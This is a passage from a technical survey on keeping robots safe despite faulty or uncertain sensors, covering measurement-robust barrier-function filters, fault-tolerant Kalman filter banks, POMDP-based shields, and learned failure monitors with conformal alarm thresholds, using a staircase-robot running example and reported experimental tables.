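A fixed margin cannot cover a sensor that stays frozen while the robot moves, unless the margin is so large that the robot hardly moves. But it can cover the error that builds up before a fault test raises an alarm. The residual test in the earlier example raised an alarm when the reading differed from an accurate prediction by about 16.5 cm. If the designers raise the error bound to 20 cm, the speed limit at 0.50 m becomes 0.20 m/s, and the alarm comes after about 0.8 seconds, while the error is still within the bound. The robot can then stop about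 33 cm from the edge. The error bound should therefore be at least as large as the biggest error the fault tests are likely to miss.

### How large should the margin be?

Designers often do not know the error bound in advance. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that the measurement-robust condition needs this bound, and that it may be impossible to satisfy even where the ordinary condition is not. They replace its right side with

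γ₁|b(x̂)| + γ₂|b(x̂)|²

The designers choose γ₁ and γ₂. If the errors are small enough, the robot stays within its original safe region. If they are somewhat larger, it stays within a slightly enlarged region, so safety degrades gradually. The designers need the error bound to calculate how far the robot might stray, but the filter can choose a command without it.

On the landing, b is −1, so the new right side is γ₁ + γ₂. Setting this sum to 0.15 gives the same speed limit as before. If the sensor then reads 20 cm too long, the robot stops 5 cm from the edge, which breaks the clearance rule but does not cause a fall.

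Nanayakkara and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a corridor, with errors that always made the robot seem further from the walls than it was. The standard filter failed at an error level of only 0.1. With both γ₁ and γ₂ set to 2, the robot was safe at that level but stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following its planned path. Very large values can even reduce safety, because they make the command change sharply when the estimate changes slightly, so the same sensor error produces a bigger error in the command.

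Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot drives. In an experiment much like the staircase example, a tracked robot had to steer around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. Its software used a camera and motion sensors to estimate its position and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, the filter tried 100 positions within that uncertainty and chose the γ₁ and γ₂ that best limited the risk. This took about 13 milliseconds, within the 20 available.

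With both values set to zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A fixed margin kept it safe, but the robot braked early and spent 35.8 seconds away from its planned path. The adjustable margin also kept the robot safe and reduced its time off the path to 16.6 seconds. Daş and colleagues also tested a margin that grew as the robot approached a boundary but did not depend on the reported uncertainty. This version was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but broke the safety limit on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed during the drive.

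The adjustable margin is only as reliable as the reported uncertainty. Daş and colleagues used a 95 percent confidence interval, so the true position should lie outside it about one time in 20 even when the software's assumptions are correct. If a sensor fault breaks those assumptions, the software may report a badly wrong position with a small uncertainty.

### Filters that expect a faulty sensor

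Another approach is to plan for particular faults. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) assume that designers can list every set of sensors that might fail together. The robot does not know which of these faults, if any, has occurred, so it runs a separate extended Kalman filter (a Kalman filter for robots with nonlinear motion) for each one, leaving out the sensors that the fault would affect. At least one of the resulting estimates is then free of faulty readings.

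The safety filter looks for a command that would be safe for every estimate. Suppose one of the staircase robot's three range sensors may be faulty. Sensor A has frozen at 50 cm, while B and C correctly read 25 cm. The estimate that leaves out A is 25 cm, and the other two are roughly halfway between the readings, at about 37 cm. The shortest estimate sets the speed limit, so the robot slows down without having to identify the faulty sensor.

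On the landing, there is always a speed that is safe for all the estimates. A robot on a narrow walkway with a drop on each side may not be so lucky, because one estimate might require it to steer left and another to steer right. In that case, Zhang and colleagues apply the following rule:

1. Find two estimates that differ by more than a chosen limit.
2. Compare each of them with a further estimate that leaves out the suspect sensors of both.
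3. Discard any estimate that differs from this further one by more than half the limit.
4. If there is still no command that is safe for all the remaining estimates, discard the estimate that fits its own sensor readings worst, and repeat until there is one.

In the example with three range sensors, the robot compares "A is faulty" with "B is faulty" by making a further estimate from C alone, which is 25 cm. This agrees with the estimate made without A but differs by about 12 cm from the estimate made without B. If the largest allowed difference is 10 cm, the robot rejects the hypothesis that B is faulty.

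This takes one Kalman filter for each possible fault, plus one for every pair of faults. With eight sensors, that means 36 filters if any one sensor may fail, and 406 if any two may fail.

The barrier function is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues train it on sample states with three aims: it should not label an unsafe state as safe, a safe command should exist near the boundary whichever fault has occurred, and the region it labels as safe should be as large as possible. If training succeeds completely and the other assumptions hold, the robot stays safe with at least a chosen probability, whichever fault on the list occurs.

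Two simulations tested the method. In the first, a mobile robot had to avoid a pedestrian and stay on the road while an attacker falsified readings from one of its two satellite-navigation sensors. In the second, a spacecraft had to keep a set distance from a satellite while one of its position readings was wrong. The new filter kept to the limits in both simulations. A learned filter that ignored faults broke them in both, and the mobile robot using it hit the pedestrian.

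These demonstrations don't prove that the guarantee held. The theorem requires the sample states to be packed ever more closely. For the mobile robot, Zhang and colleagues used 32,768 samples spaced 0.125 apart. For the spacecraft, they used only 4,096 samples spaced 1 apart, although the spacecraft was allowed to come within 0.25 of the satellite. Gaps of that size could contain unsampled states in which no safe command exists.

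The list of faults is a bigger limitation. Much like the 2s condition, the method also requires the remaining sensors to be sufficient after the robot leaves out those affected by any two faults on the list. The aircraft on Flight 888T would have failed this test. To prepare for two of its three angle-of-attack sensors freezing, the designers would have had to list every pair of sensors, and leaving out any two different pairs leaves no sensors.

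### Which way around an obstacle?

A filter can also be too cautious about ordinary estimation errors. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) describes a filter that looks for a command meeting the condition in every possible state, without the simplification that Dean and colleagues use. This protects the robot but makes it slow down or stop when an obstacle is straight ahead. The robot should steer right if the obstacle is slightly to the left and steer left if it is slightly to the right, so no single turn suits both cases.

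Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, propose two filters that avoid this indecision. The first, the drift-measurement-robust or DMR filter, uses the worst case for only part of the condition:

lowest possible value of [a(x) + αh(x)] + b(x̂) × u ≥ 0

The filter finds the lowest value of the bracket over all states within the error bound. This minimum accounts for uncertainty in how close the obstacle is and how fast the robot is already approaching it. The filter relies only on the estimate for the effect of the command, including which way to steer.

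The remaining danger is that the command has a different effect in the true state. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate how much less effective that command might be in any other possible state. If the command satisfies the condition by at least that much, it is certain to be safe, provided the error bound is correct. On the landing, commands have the same effect everywhere, so the check always succeeds and the speed limit is again 0.25 m/s. Near an obstacle, the check may fail, and the filter then cannot guarantee that the command is safe. Rober and colleagues report how many collisions occurred but not how often the check succeeded.

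The second filter, the neural measurement-robust (NMR) filter, replaces the search for the lowest value with a small neural network that takes the state estimate and the error bound and outputs how much margin to add. The network first learns to reproduce the DMR filter's margins for random states and error bounds. It then controls simulated robots whose state estimates are wrong by a random but constant amount. This second stage of training penalises the network when the true state becomes unsafe or nearly so, when the filter changes the proposed command, and when the margin is large. The network therefore learns to reduce the margin where the robot has room to spare, but the NMR filter has no formal guarantee.

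Rober and colleagues first simulated a robot that moved on a flat surface towards a goal behind a round obstacle. They varied the maximum error in the position estimate from 0 to 0.5 metres in each direction and ran 1,000 attempts at each level. The DMR and NMR filters had no collisions at any level. The adjustable filter from Daş and colleagues had no collisions when the maximum error was 0.2 metres or less, but had some at 0.3 metres and above. The filter that covered every possible state often took much longer to reach the goal or ran out of time.

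They then repeated the test with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, which also had to stay within limits on its tilt and height. The table gives the results of 1,000 flights per filter with ε set to 0.3.

| Filter | Unsafe flights (percent) | Ran out of time (percent) | Average time to goal (seconds) | Computing time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 0 | 4.33 | 0.01 |
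| Standard | 17.7 | 0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Adjustable margin | 15.7 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| Every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| DMR | 0 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| NMR | 0 | 0 | 4.56 | 0.57 |

Three filters had no unsafe flights, and they differ much more in computing time than in flight time, where the differences are small. The filter that covers every possible state takes 45 milliseconds per step, so it could update its command only about 22 times a second on the desktop computer in the test, and a drone's own computer would probably be slower. The NMR filter computes almost as fast as the standard one.

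Even with no unsafe flights in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000. The test also suited the NMR filter, because the errors stayed constant within each attempt, as they had in its training. The result could be different if the errors drifted or jumped suddenly.

An experiment on a real four-legged Unitree Go2 did include drift. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own joint and motion sensors to estimate its position. In earlier runs, it had underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent. Rober and colleagues added a constant sideways error of 15 cm and ran ten trials with each filter, from starting points spread across the room. The robot hit the first obstacle once and the second twice with the standard filter, and had no collisions with the NMR filter.

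With only ten trials per filter, all three collisions would fall among the standard filter's trials about one time in ten even if the two filters were equally safe. The recorded paths make chance a less likely explanation, because the collisions match the errors in the estimate. The sideways error led to the collision with the first obstacle. By the second obstacle, the robot had walked further than it had estimated, so the standard filter corrected its path too late.

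The NMR filter also received an error bound that grew during each trial to cover the drift and the added sideways error. Rober and colleagues could set that bound because they had measured the drift beforehand and chosen the sideways error themselves. A robot whose sensor fails unexpectedly has no such bound. The staircase robot with the frozen sensor did have an error bound, but it was correct for only 0.6 seconds.

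## Shields that reason about every state the robot might be in

An error bound separates the states the robot might be in from those it cannot be in, but it does not distinguish an almost certain state from a barely possible one. A shield can make finer decisions if it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. It can then block an action when the robot is too likely to be in a state where that action would be catastrophic.

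### The model and the belief update

The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a takes the robot from state s to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. "Partially observable" means that the robot receives an observation o instead of the state. Each state s produces observation o with probability Z(o|s).

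Suppose the designers of the staircase robot divide its distance from the edge into three bands: near (under 20 cm), middle (20 to 40 cm) and far (40 to 60 cm). A forward action moves the robot one band closer, and from the near band it carries the robot over the edge. The sensor reports a band, with these probabilities:

| True band | Reports "near" | Reports "middle" | Reports "far" |
|---|---|---|---|
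| Near | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Far | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

After each action and observation, the robot updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) = Z(o|s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / total

The sum runs over all the old states s, and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the robot's belief is 0.7 for far and 0.3 for middle, and it drives forward, the update has three steps:

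1. Predict the effect of the action. The belief becomes 0.7 for middle and 0.3 for near.
2. Multiply by the probability of the report. If the sensor reports "middle", the results are 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 for middle and 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 for near.
3. Divide by the total, 0.59. The new belief is 0.949 for middle and 0.051 for near.

Another forward action would be safe in the middle band and catastrophic in the near one, so it is safe with probability 0.949. A shield that requires at least 0.90 allows the action, and one that requires 0.95 blocks it.

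A Kalman filter makes the same kind of update, but its belief is always a bell curve. A POMDP belief can have any shape, so it can represent that the robot is at one end of a corridor or the other and certainly not in between.

### Support-based shields

Designers rarely know all the probabilities in such a table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that doesn't need them. It tracks only the belief support, the set of states with a probability above zero. After each action and observation, the shield updates the support to all the states that the robot could have reached from the old support and that could have produced the observation.

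In the landing example, the support after the "middle" report is {middle, near}. The shield blocks the forward action because the near band is possible, however unlikely. If the robot stands still, further reports of "near" or "middle" leave the support unchanged, since either band can produce either report. A report of "far" rules out the near band, which never produces it. If the robot is in the middle band, a "far" report takes ten readings on average, or one second at ten readings a second. The robot can then drive forward once.

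Checking one step ahead is not always enough. A rover that has not crashed may still have too little fuel to reach a refuelling station, which leaves it with no good action. Carr and colleagues therefore work out in advance which supports are "winning", meaning that some way of acting from them is certain to avoid every bad state and eventually reach the goal. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is also winning.

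A robot restricted to these actions never enters a bad state, during training or afterwards. The guarantee requires a correct list of the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen. Leaving out a transition that can happen invalidates the guarantee. The robot will also eventually reach its goal if it keeps trying all the allowed actions, but there is no limit on how long that might take.

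Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated grid worlds. Over 5,000 training episodes, an agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, broke the safety rules in 3,153 episodes on average without the shield and in none with it. Switching the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27.

The shield also made learning faster in most of these worlds. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each action moves it. It can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. A robot choosing actions at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, random actions led to the exit after about 47 steps, so the learner started earning rewards much sooner.

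Giving a learner the same information without enforcing it was much less effective. In Obstacle, a learner that received the belief support and the list of allowed actions, but could choose other actions, did far worse than a shielded learner that received only the plain observations.

The shield sped up learning only slightly in Evade, where the robot has to escape a faster robot. Random actions reached the exit about 1 percent of the time without the shield and 8 percent with it, so the learner still went many episodes without a reward. In Refuel, where a rover has limited fuel, unshielded learners did better than shielded ones when episodes were very short, because they were free to risk running out of fuel in order to reach the goal in time.

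The number of possible supports roughly doubles with each extra state, which makes shields for large problems hard to compute. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) needed 6,314 seconds to compute a shield for a version of Obstacle with 257 states, and ran out of time on one with 401. They then divided the larger version into parts, computed a shield for each and allowed only the actions that every part's shield allowed. This took 1,605 seconds.

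Sensor faults are a more basic difficulty, because the shield relies on some observations being impossible in certain states. On the landing, it lets the robot move after a "far" report only because the table gives that report zero probability in the near band. If the sensor can freeze at "far", the zero is wrong, and the robot could drive over the edge. If the designers replace the zero with even a tiny probability, no report can rule out the near band, and the robot in the example never moves again.

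### The interval shield

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses probabilities but treats them as uncertain estimates. Its shield assumes that the designers know exactly how actions change the state but have only limited data on how often perception goes wrong. Building and running the shield takes five steps.

A shield for a robot that knows its state lists, for each state, the actions that keep the robot inside a safe region with probability at least γ. On the landing, it allows driving forward in the middle and far bands, but not in the near one.

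The designers run the perception system on labelled data and count how often each true state produces each output. These counts form a confusion matrix. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents one made from 11,108 labelled samples for TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline.

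**Each count becomes an interval.** If the range sensor reported "middle" in 20 of 200 readings from the near band, the best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The Clopper-Pearson method sets the lower limit at the rate where 20 or more errors would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit at the rate where 20 or fewer would. Here the limits are about 6 and 15 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. With 200 errors in 2,000 readings, the interval narrows to about 9 to 11 percent. If an error never occurred in 200 readings, its rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent.

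The shield carries forward a set of beliefs, because each combination of error rates within the intervals gives a different belief after an observation. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, because its corners multiply at every step. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. They calculate these limits by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. The limits enclose every belief that could be correct, along with some that could not.

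For each action, the shield finds the lowest probability that the action is safe under any belief within the limits. It allows the action only if this probability is at least β, a threshold the designers choose.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the last two steps with a robot that does not move and has only two possible states. Its belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief and the probability in state 1 are at their lowest, and the probability in state 2 is at its highest:

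0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case probability of being safe is 0.538, so a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a belief of 0.727 and allow it.

### What the guarantee is worth

If the intervals contain the true error rates, each allowed action is one that the perfect-knowledge shield would also allow, with a probability of at least β. Such an action keeps the robot in the safe region with a probability of at least γ. The robot therefore gets through one step safely with a probability of at least βγ, and through H steps with a probability of at least

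(βγ)^H

This holds only if every interval contains the true error rate. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, so it has 256 error rates. To be 95 percent sure that all the intervals are right, the designers could allow each one only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals much wider.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with time. The table compares the guarantee with what happened in 200 simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 steps at each threshold. In these tests, by Scarbro and Mangal, γ was 1.

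| β | Guaranteed chance of staying safe (percent) | Runs without a failure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9 | 56.5 |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 74.5 |
| 0.95 | 35.8 | 66.0 |

The guarantee is much lower than the results because it assumes that every allowed action is as risky as the threshold permits. But it is the only figure the proof supports, and 20 steps take just two seconds at ten decisions a second. A 99 percent guarantee over 1,000 steps would require a β of about 0.99999. If error rates are measured only to within a few percentage points, useful actions would seldom reach that threshold.

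### Failing and getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, an aircraft had to stay close to the centreline and point roughly along it. The version of Obstacle they used had 50 states and only three possible observations. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. A run could fail, finish safely or get stuck because the shield had blocked every action.

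The experiments tested three shields besides the interval shield and the support-based shield. The first used a single belief, calculated from the best estimate of each error rate. The second sampled up to 500 beliefs from the set that the intervals allow, which is faster but can miss the worst one. The third used only the latest observation. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs with each outcome when each shield used the threshold that gave it the lowest failure rate.

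| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | Stuck | Safe | Obstacle: failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 |
| Single belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 | 8.5 | 86 | 5.5 |
| Latest observation only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Support-based | 9 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

The interval shield failed less often than the single belief on both tasks. On Obstacle, much of the improvement came from stopping the robot. Of the runs that did not get stuck, 28 percent failed with the interval shield and 34 percent with the single belief.

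The TaxiNet result depends heavily on the threshold, β. The interval shield's figures come from β = 0.90 and the single-belief shield's from β = 0.95. With both at 0.90, the interval shield failed in 25.5 percent of runs and the single-belief shield in 36 percent, but the single-belief shield got stuck in only 1 percent and finished safely in 63 percent. With both at 0.95, the failure rates were nearly the same, at 34 percent for the interval shield and 35.5 percent for the single-belief shield. A stricter threshold would not normally raise the interval shield's failure rate from 25.5 to 34 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 16, so the 25.5 percent figure may be partly luck.

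The support-based shield did badly on TaxiNet because no support was winning. Almost any position could produce almost any output, and the shield gave a position with a 0.01% probability the same weight as one with a 50% probability. Using probabilities made the task possible, but even the interval shield failed in a quarter of the runs. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the camera readings, which often fit several positions that need different steering.

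These tests drew the error rates at random from within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the rates that caused the most failures, and kept those rates fixed throughout each run. On TaxiNet, the interval shield then failed in 27 percent of runs and got stuck in 34.5 percent, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5 percent and got stuck in 14 percent. On Obstacle, the interval shield failed in 7.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 78.5 percent, while the single-belief shield failed in 12 percent and got stuck in 56.5 percent.

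The single-belief shield failed less often on Obstacle with the rates meant to be hostile than with random ones. The search looked for rates that made the interval shield fail, and it tested each candidate on only five runs, so it probably did not find the worst rates for either shield.

### Tasks too large for the interval shield

Two more tasks were too large for the interval shield. One was CartPole, which had 82 states and in which a cart balances a pole. The other was a 344-state version of Refuel in which the robot could not observe whether it had crashed or run out of fuel.

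The interval shield would have added little on CartPole, because each observation almost identified the state and the other four shields failed in at most 3 percent of runs and never got stuck. Refuel was harder. At its safest threshold, the single-belief shield avoided every failure but got stuck in 84 percent of runs. The shield that used only the latest observation, with β at 0.50, failed in 3 percent of runs and finished safely in the other 97 percent. A designer who could accept a few failures would choose this second shield, but its failure rate is far too high for a robot beside a staircase.

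Even on TaxiNet, with only 16 states, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on a server processor. A robot that decides ten times a second would have 17 milliseconds left per decision for everything else. The sampled beliefs took 21 milliseconds, and the single belief took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

The simplified limits also make the interval shield stricter than necessary. On TaxiNet, its worst-case probability that an action was safe averaged about 0.05 lower than the worst case among sampled beliefs. Some of that gap may be real danger that the samples missed. But with β at 0.95, the shield allows only a 0.05 probability of danger, so an error of this size could block a perfectly safe action.

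### A shield that uses sets of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, simpler shield. It uses conformal prediction, which calibrates a perception system on recorded data so that it outputs a set of states containing the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. It needs no belief update, but it does not use earlier observations and treats all the states in the set alike.

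They tested it on images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. Raising the chosen probability made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs on the same simulated images. With the conformal shield set to a probability of 99.5 percent, the robot failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. At 95 percent, it never got stuck but failed in 75 percent of runs. With the interval shield, it failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent.

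A mismatch between where the robot drives and where the data was recorded also affects the two shields differently. The conformal shield's probability is an average over the recorded images, which came from robots placed at random on the taxiway. If perception works badly near the edges and the robot often drives there, the set will omit the true state more often than the designers intended. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues left a safety guarantee under these conditions to future work. The interval shield uses a separate error rate for each state, so visiting some states more often does not make its rates wrong.

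This advantage depends on how finely the designers divide the states. With the range sensor's usual noise, a robot in the near band gets a reading above 20 cm about 42 percent of the time at 19 cm from the edge, and about 0.1 percent of the time at 5 cm. An error rate measured over the whole band is wrong for a robot that spends most of its time at one end.

### Faults missing from the labelled data

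The intervals account for the limited amount of data, but not for a change in conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and measures the error rates of each group separately. If a shield's intervals were built from bright images alone, the error rates after sunset could lie well outside them. More bright images would narrow the intervals, making them even less likely to include the rates for dark images.

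A sensor fault can change the error rates much more than darkness does. Suppose the designers take 200 readings in each band on the landing, and the sensor never reports "far" from the near band. The interval for that error rate runs from 0 to 1.8 percent. If the sensor then freezes at "far" while the robot is in the near band, the true rate rises to 100 percent.

If the robot's initial belief gives the near and far bands equal probability, the shield's highest estimate for the near band falls to 2.1 percent after one frozen report and 0.05 percent after two. A shield with β = 0.95 lets the robot drive forward after the first report. Each repetition makes the belief more wrong and more certain, because the update counts it as new evidence. Scarbro and Mangal's tests could not reveal this, because even the hostile error rates came from within the intervals.

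The designers can account for a fault they anticipate by making the sensor's condition part of the state. Suppose they give the sensor a 0.1 percent chance of being frozen at "far". A healthy sensor in the far band reports "far" only 90 percent of the time, so a long run of identical reports becomes evidence of freezing. With a single belief and β = 0.95, the shield would allow forward actions until it had received 39 identical reports, which would take about four seconds, and would then begin to block them.

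This requires knowing how often the sensor freezes, which is part of the transition model that Scarbro and Mangal assume is exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead puts Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals on the transition probabilities, but it assumes the robot observes its state perfectly. In three simulated environments, shields built from these intervals met the required level of safety, though with lower rewards, while shields built from the best estimates often missed it when data were limited.

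Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that no number of observations can prove that a transition never happens. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability, so that enough data would almost certainly reveal it. For a sensor that freezes once in several years, that minimum would have to be so low that designers would need years of recordings to rule the fault out.

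## Learned monitors and the calibration of their alarms

A learned monitor condenses what the robot sees or plans into a single danger score and compares it with an alarm threshold. Unlike a shield, it does not need a list of the states the robot might be in. Nobody can write such a list for an arm that folds a rope using camera images, because the rope can take too many shapes.

### Scores from the robot's own plans

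Many policies trained on demonstrations plan in overlapping chunks. A policy might plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then plan another 16, so the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel that checks whether the two plans agree where they overlap.

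Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures how much the new set differs overall from the old one. Comparing single plans would not work because these policies choose partly at random. A policy might plan to pass an obstacle on the left one moment and on the right the next, and either route could be fine. Sentinel adds up the differences between sets during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that about 95 percent of recorded successful runs stayed below.

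A policy can also be consistently wrong, for instance by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel also sends video of the robot and a description of the task to a vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which may be fast enough for a stalled arm but is too slow for a robot half a metre from a staircase.

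Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table, using ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency score caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. GPT-4o caught nine and raised none. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the consistency score alone caught 44 percent of failures, and the combination caught 93 percent.

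*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that scores both the policy's inputs and its plans.

The input score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. It uses two neural networks, one with random weights that never change and a second that learns to copy the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network copies well on familiar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the score.

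The plan score measures how undecided the policy is. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans, divides the space around the robot into cells, and counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each cell at a given moment. If p_c is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy is

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c

If half the plans put the hand in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half put it in one cell to the right, the policy has two clear options and the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the policy has no clear option and the entropy is 4 bits. FIPER adds up the entropies for all the moments in the plan.

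FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene therefore causes no alarm as long as there is little uncertainty in the policy's planned actions.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, a Franka robot arm sorted and stacked blocks, and a simpler robot pushed a T-shaped object into position. The two real-world tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel with a Franka arm and the chair task from Sentinel. In most test runs, the objects or their starting positions differed from those in training.

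FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but raised a false alarm in 35 percent of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was 78 percent over the five tasks, compared with 69 percent for the best of four earlier methods and 50 percent for guessing. On average, it raised its first correct alarm after 30 percent of the maximum run length. A variant that raised an alarm when either of its two scores was too high caught nearly every failure, but gave false alarms in 95 percent of successful runs.

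### Early warning or elapsed time?

Part of this success may come from the length of the runs rather than from cameras or plans. A run usually ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failing run continues until time is up, so a monitor can do well just by flagging the runs that last longest.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the danger score with a clock that counted steps and used no sensors. The study calibrated the clock the same way as FIPER and ran both on the recordings published by Römer and colleagues. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. The last column covers only runs that were still going a quarter of the way through the longest test run. The clock scores exactly 50 percent there because all those runs have lasted equally long by then.

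| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1 | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2 | 50.0 | 60.1 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 71.2 | 97.1 | 53.3 |
| Folding a rope | 85.0 | 85.0 | 66.9 |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9 | 100.0 | Too few runs |

Every failed run with the T-shape lasted the full 38 steps, so the clock detected all of them, and it raised false alarms in only about 6 percent of the successful runs. It did badly on stacking because its threshold, which was set from the successful calibration runs, was too late for the test runs.

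Li and colleagues also derive the best balanced accuracy that any clock could reach:

½ (1 + D⁺)

D⁺ is the largest amount by which the share of successful runs that have ended by a given step exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended by then. If 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures have ended by that step, D⁺ is 0.8 and a clock can reach at most 90 percent. This limit was at least 76 percent in 21 of 25 published sets of runs from FIPER, Sentinel and a third detector, SAFE.

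An experiment with 816 new simulated runs confirmed the cause. The clock scored 96.5 percent when runs ended at success, but 50 percent when every run lasted equally long.

FIPER gives some early warning. When Li and colleagues gave less credit for later alarms, the clock baseline was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on stacking and rope folding. Among runs still going at the quarter mark, FIPER did better than chance on the sorting and stacking tasks. On the T-shape task, it did no better than chance at any of the times they checked.

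Sentinel's total also grows as a run goes on, so it partly reflects elapsed time. On the real chair task, a baseline using only elapsed time reached 90 percent, versions of the consistency score reached 75 to 85 percent, and GPT-4o reached 95 percent. With only 20 runs, the gap between GPT-4o and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

In 1,248 new simulated attempts of equal length, Li and colleagues compared a monitor that used the robot's measured state and actions with one that also used camera images. With images, the probability that the monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful one rose by only 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the team had set in advance as a useful improvement. Images may still be useful to monitors, since the test covered only two tasks and one simple way of scoring images, and the actions already reflected what the policy had seen.

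A clock would be useless on the landing because a fall ends the run immediately, so failed runs would tend to be the shorter ones.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Sentinel, FIPER and many similar monitors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, the method behind the shield that used sets of states. To limit false alarms, the designers follow these steps:

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the score.
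2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In new runs, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds this value.

For 50 runs and an α of 0.05, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th of the 50 scores.

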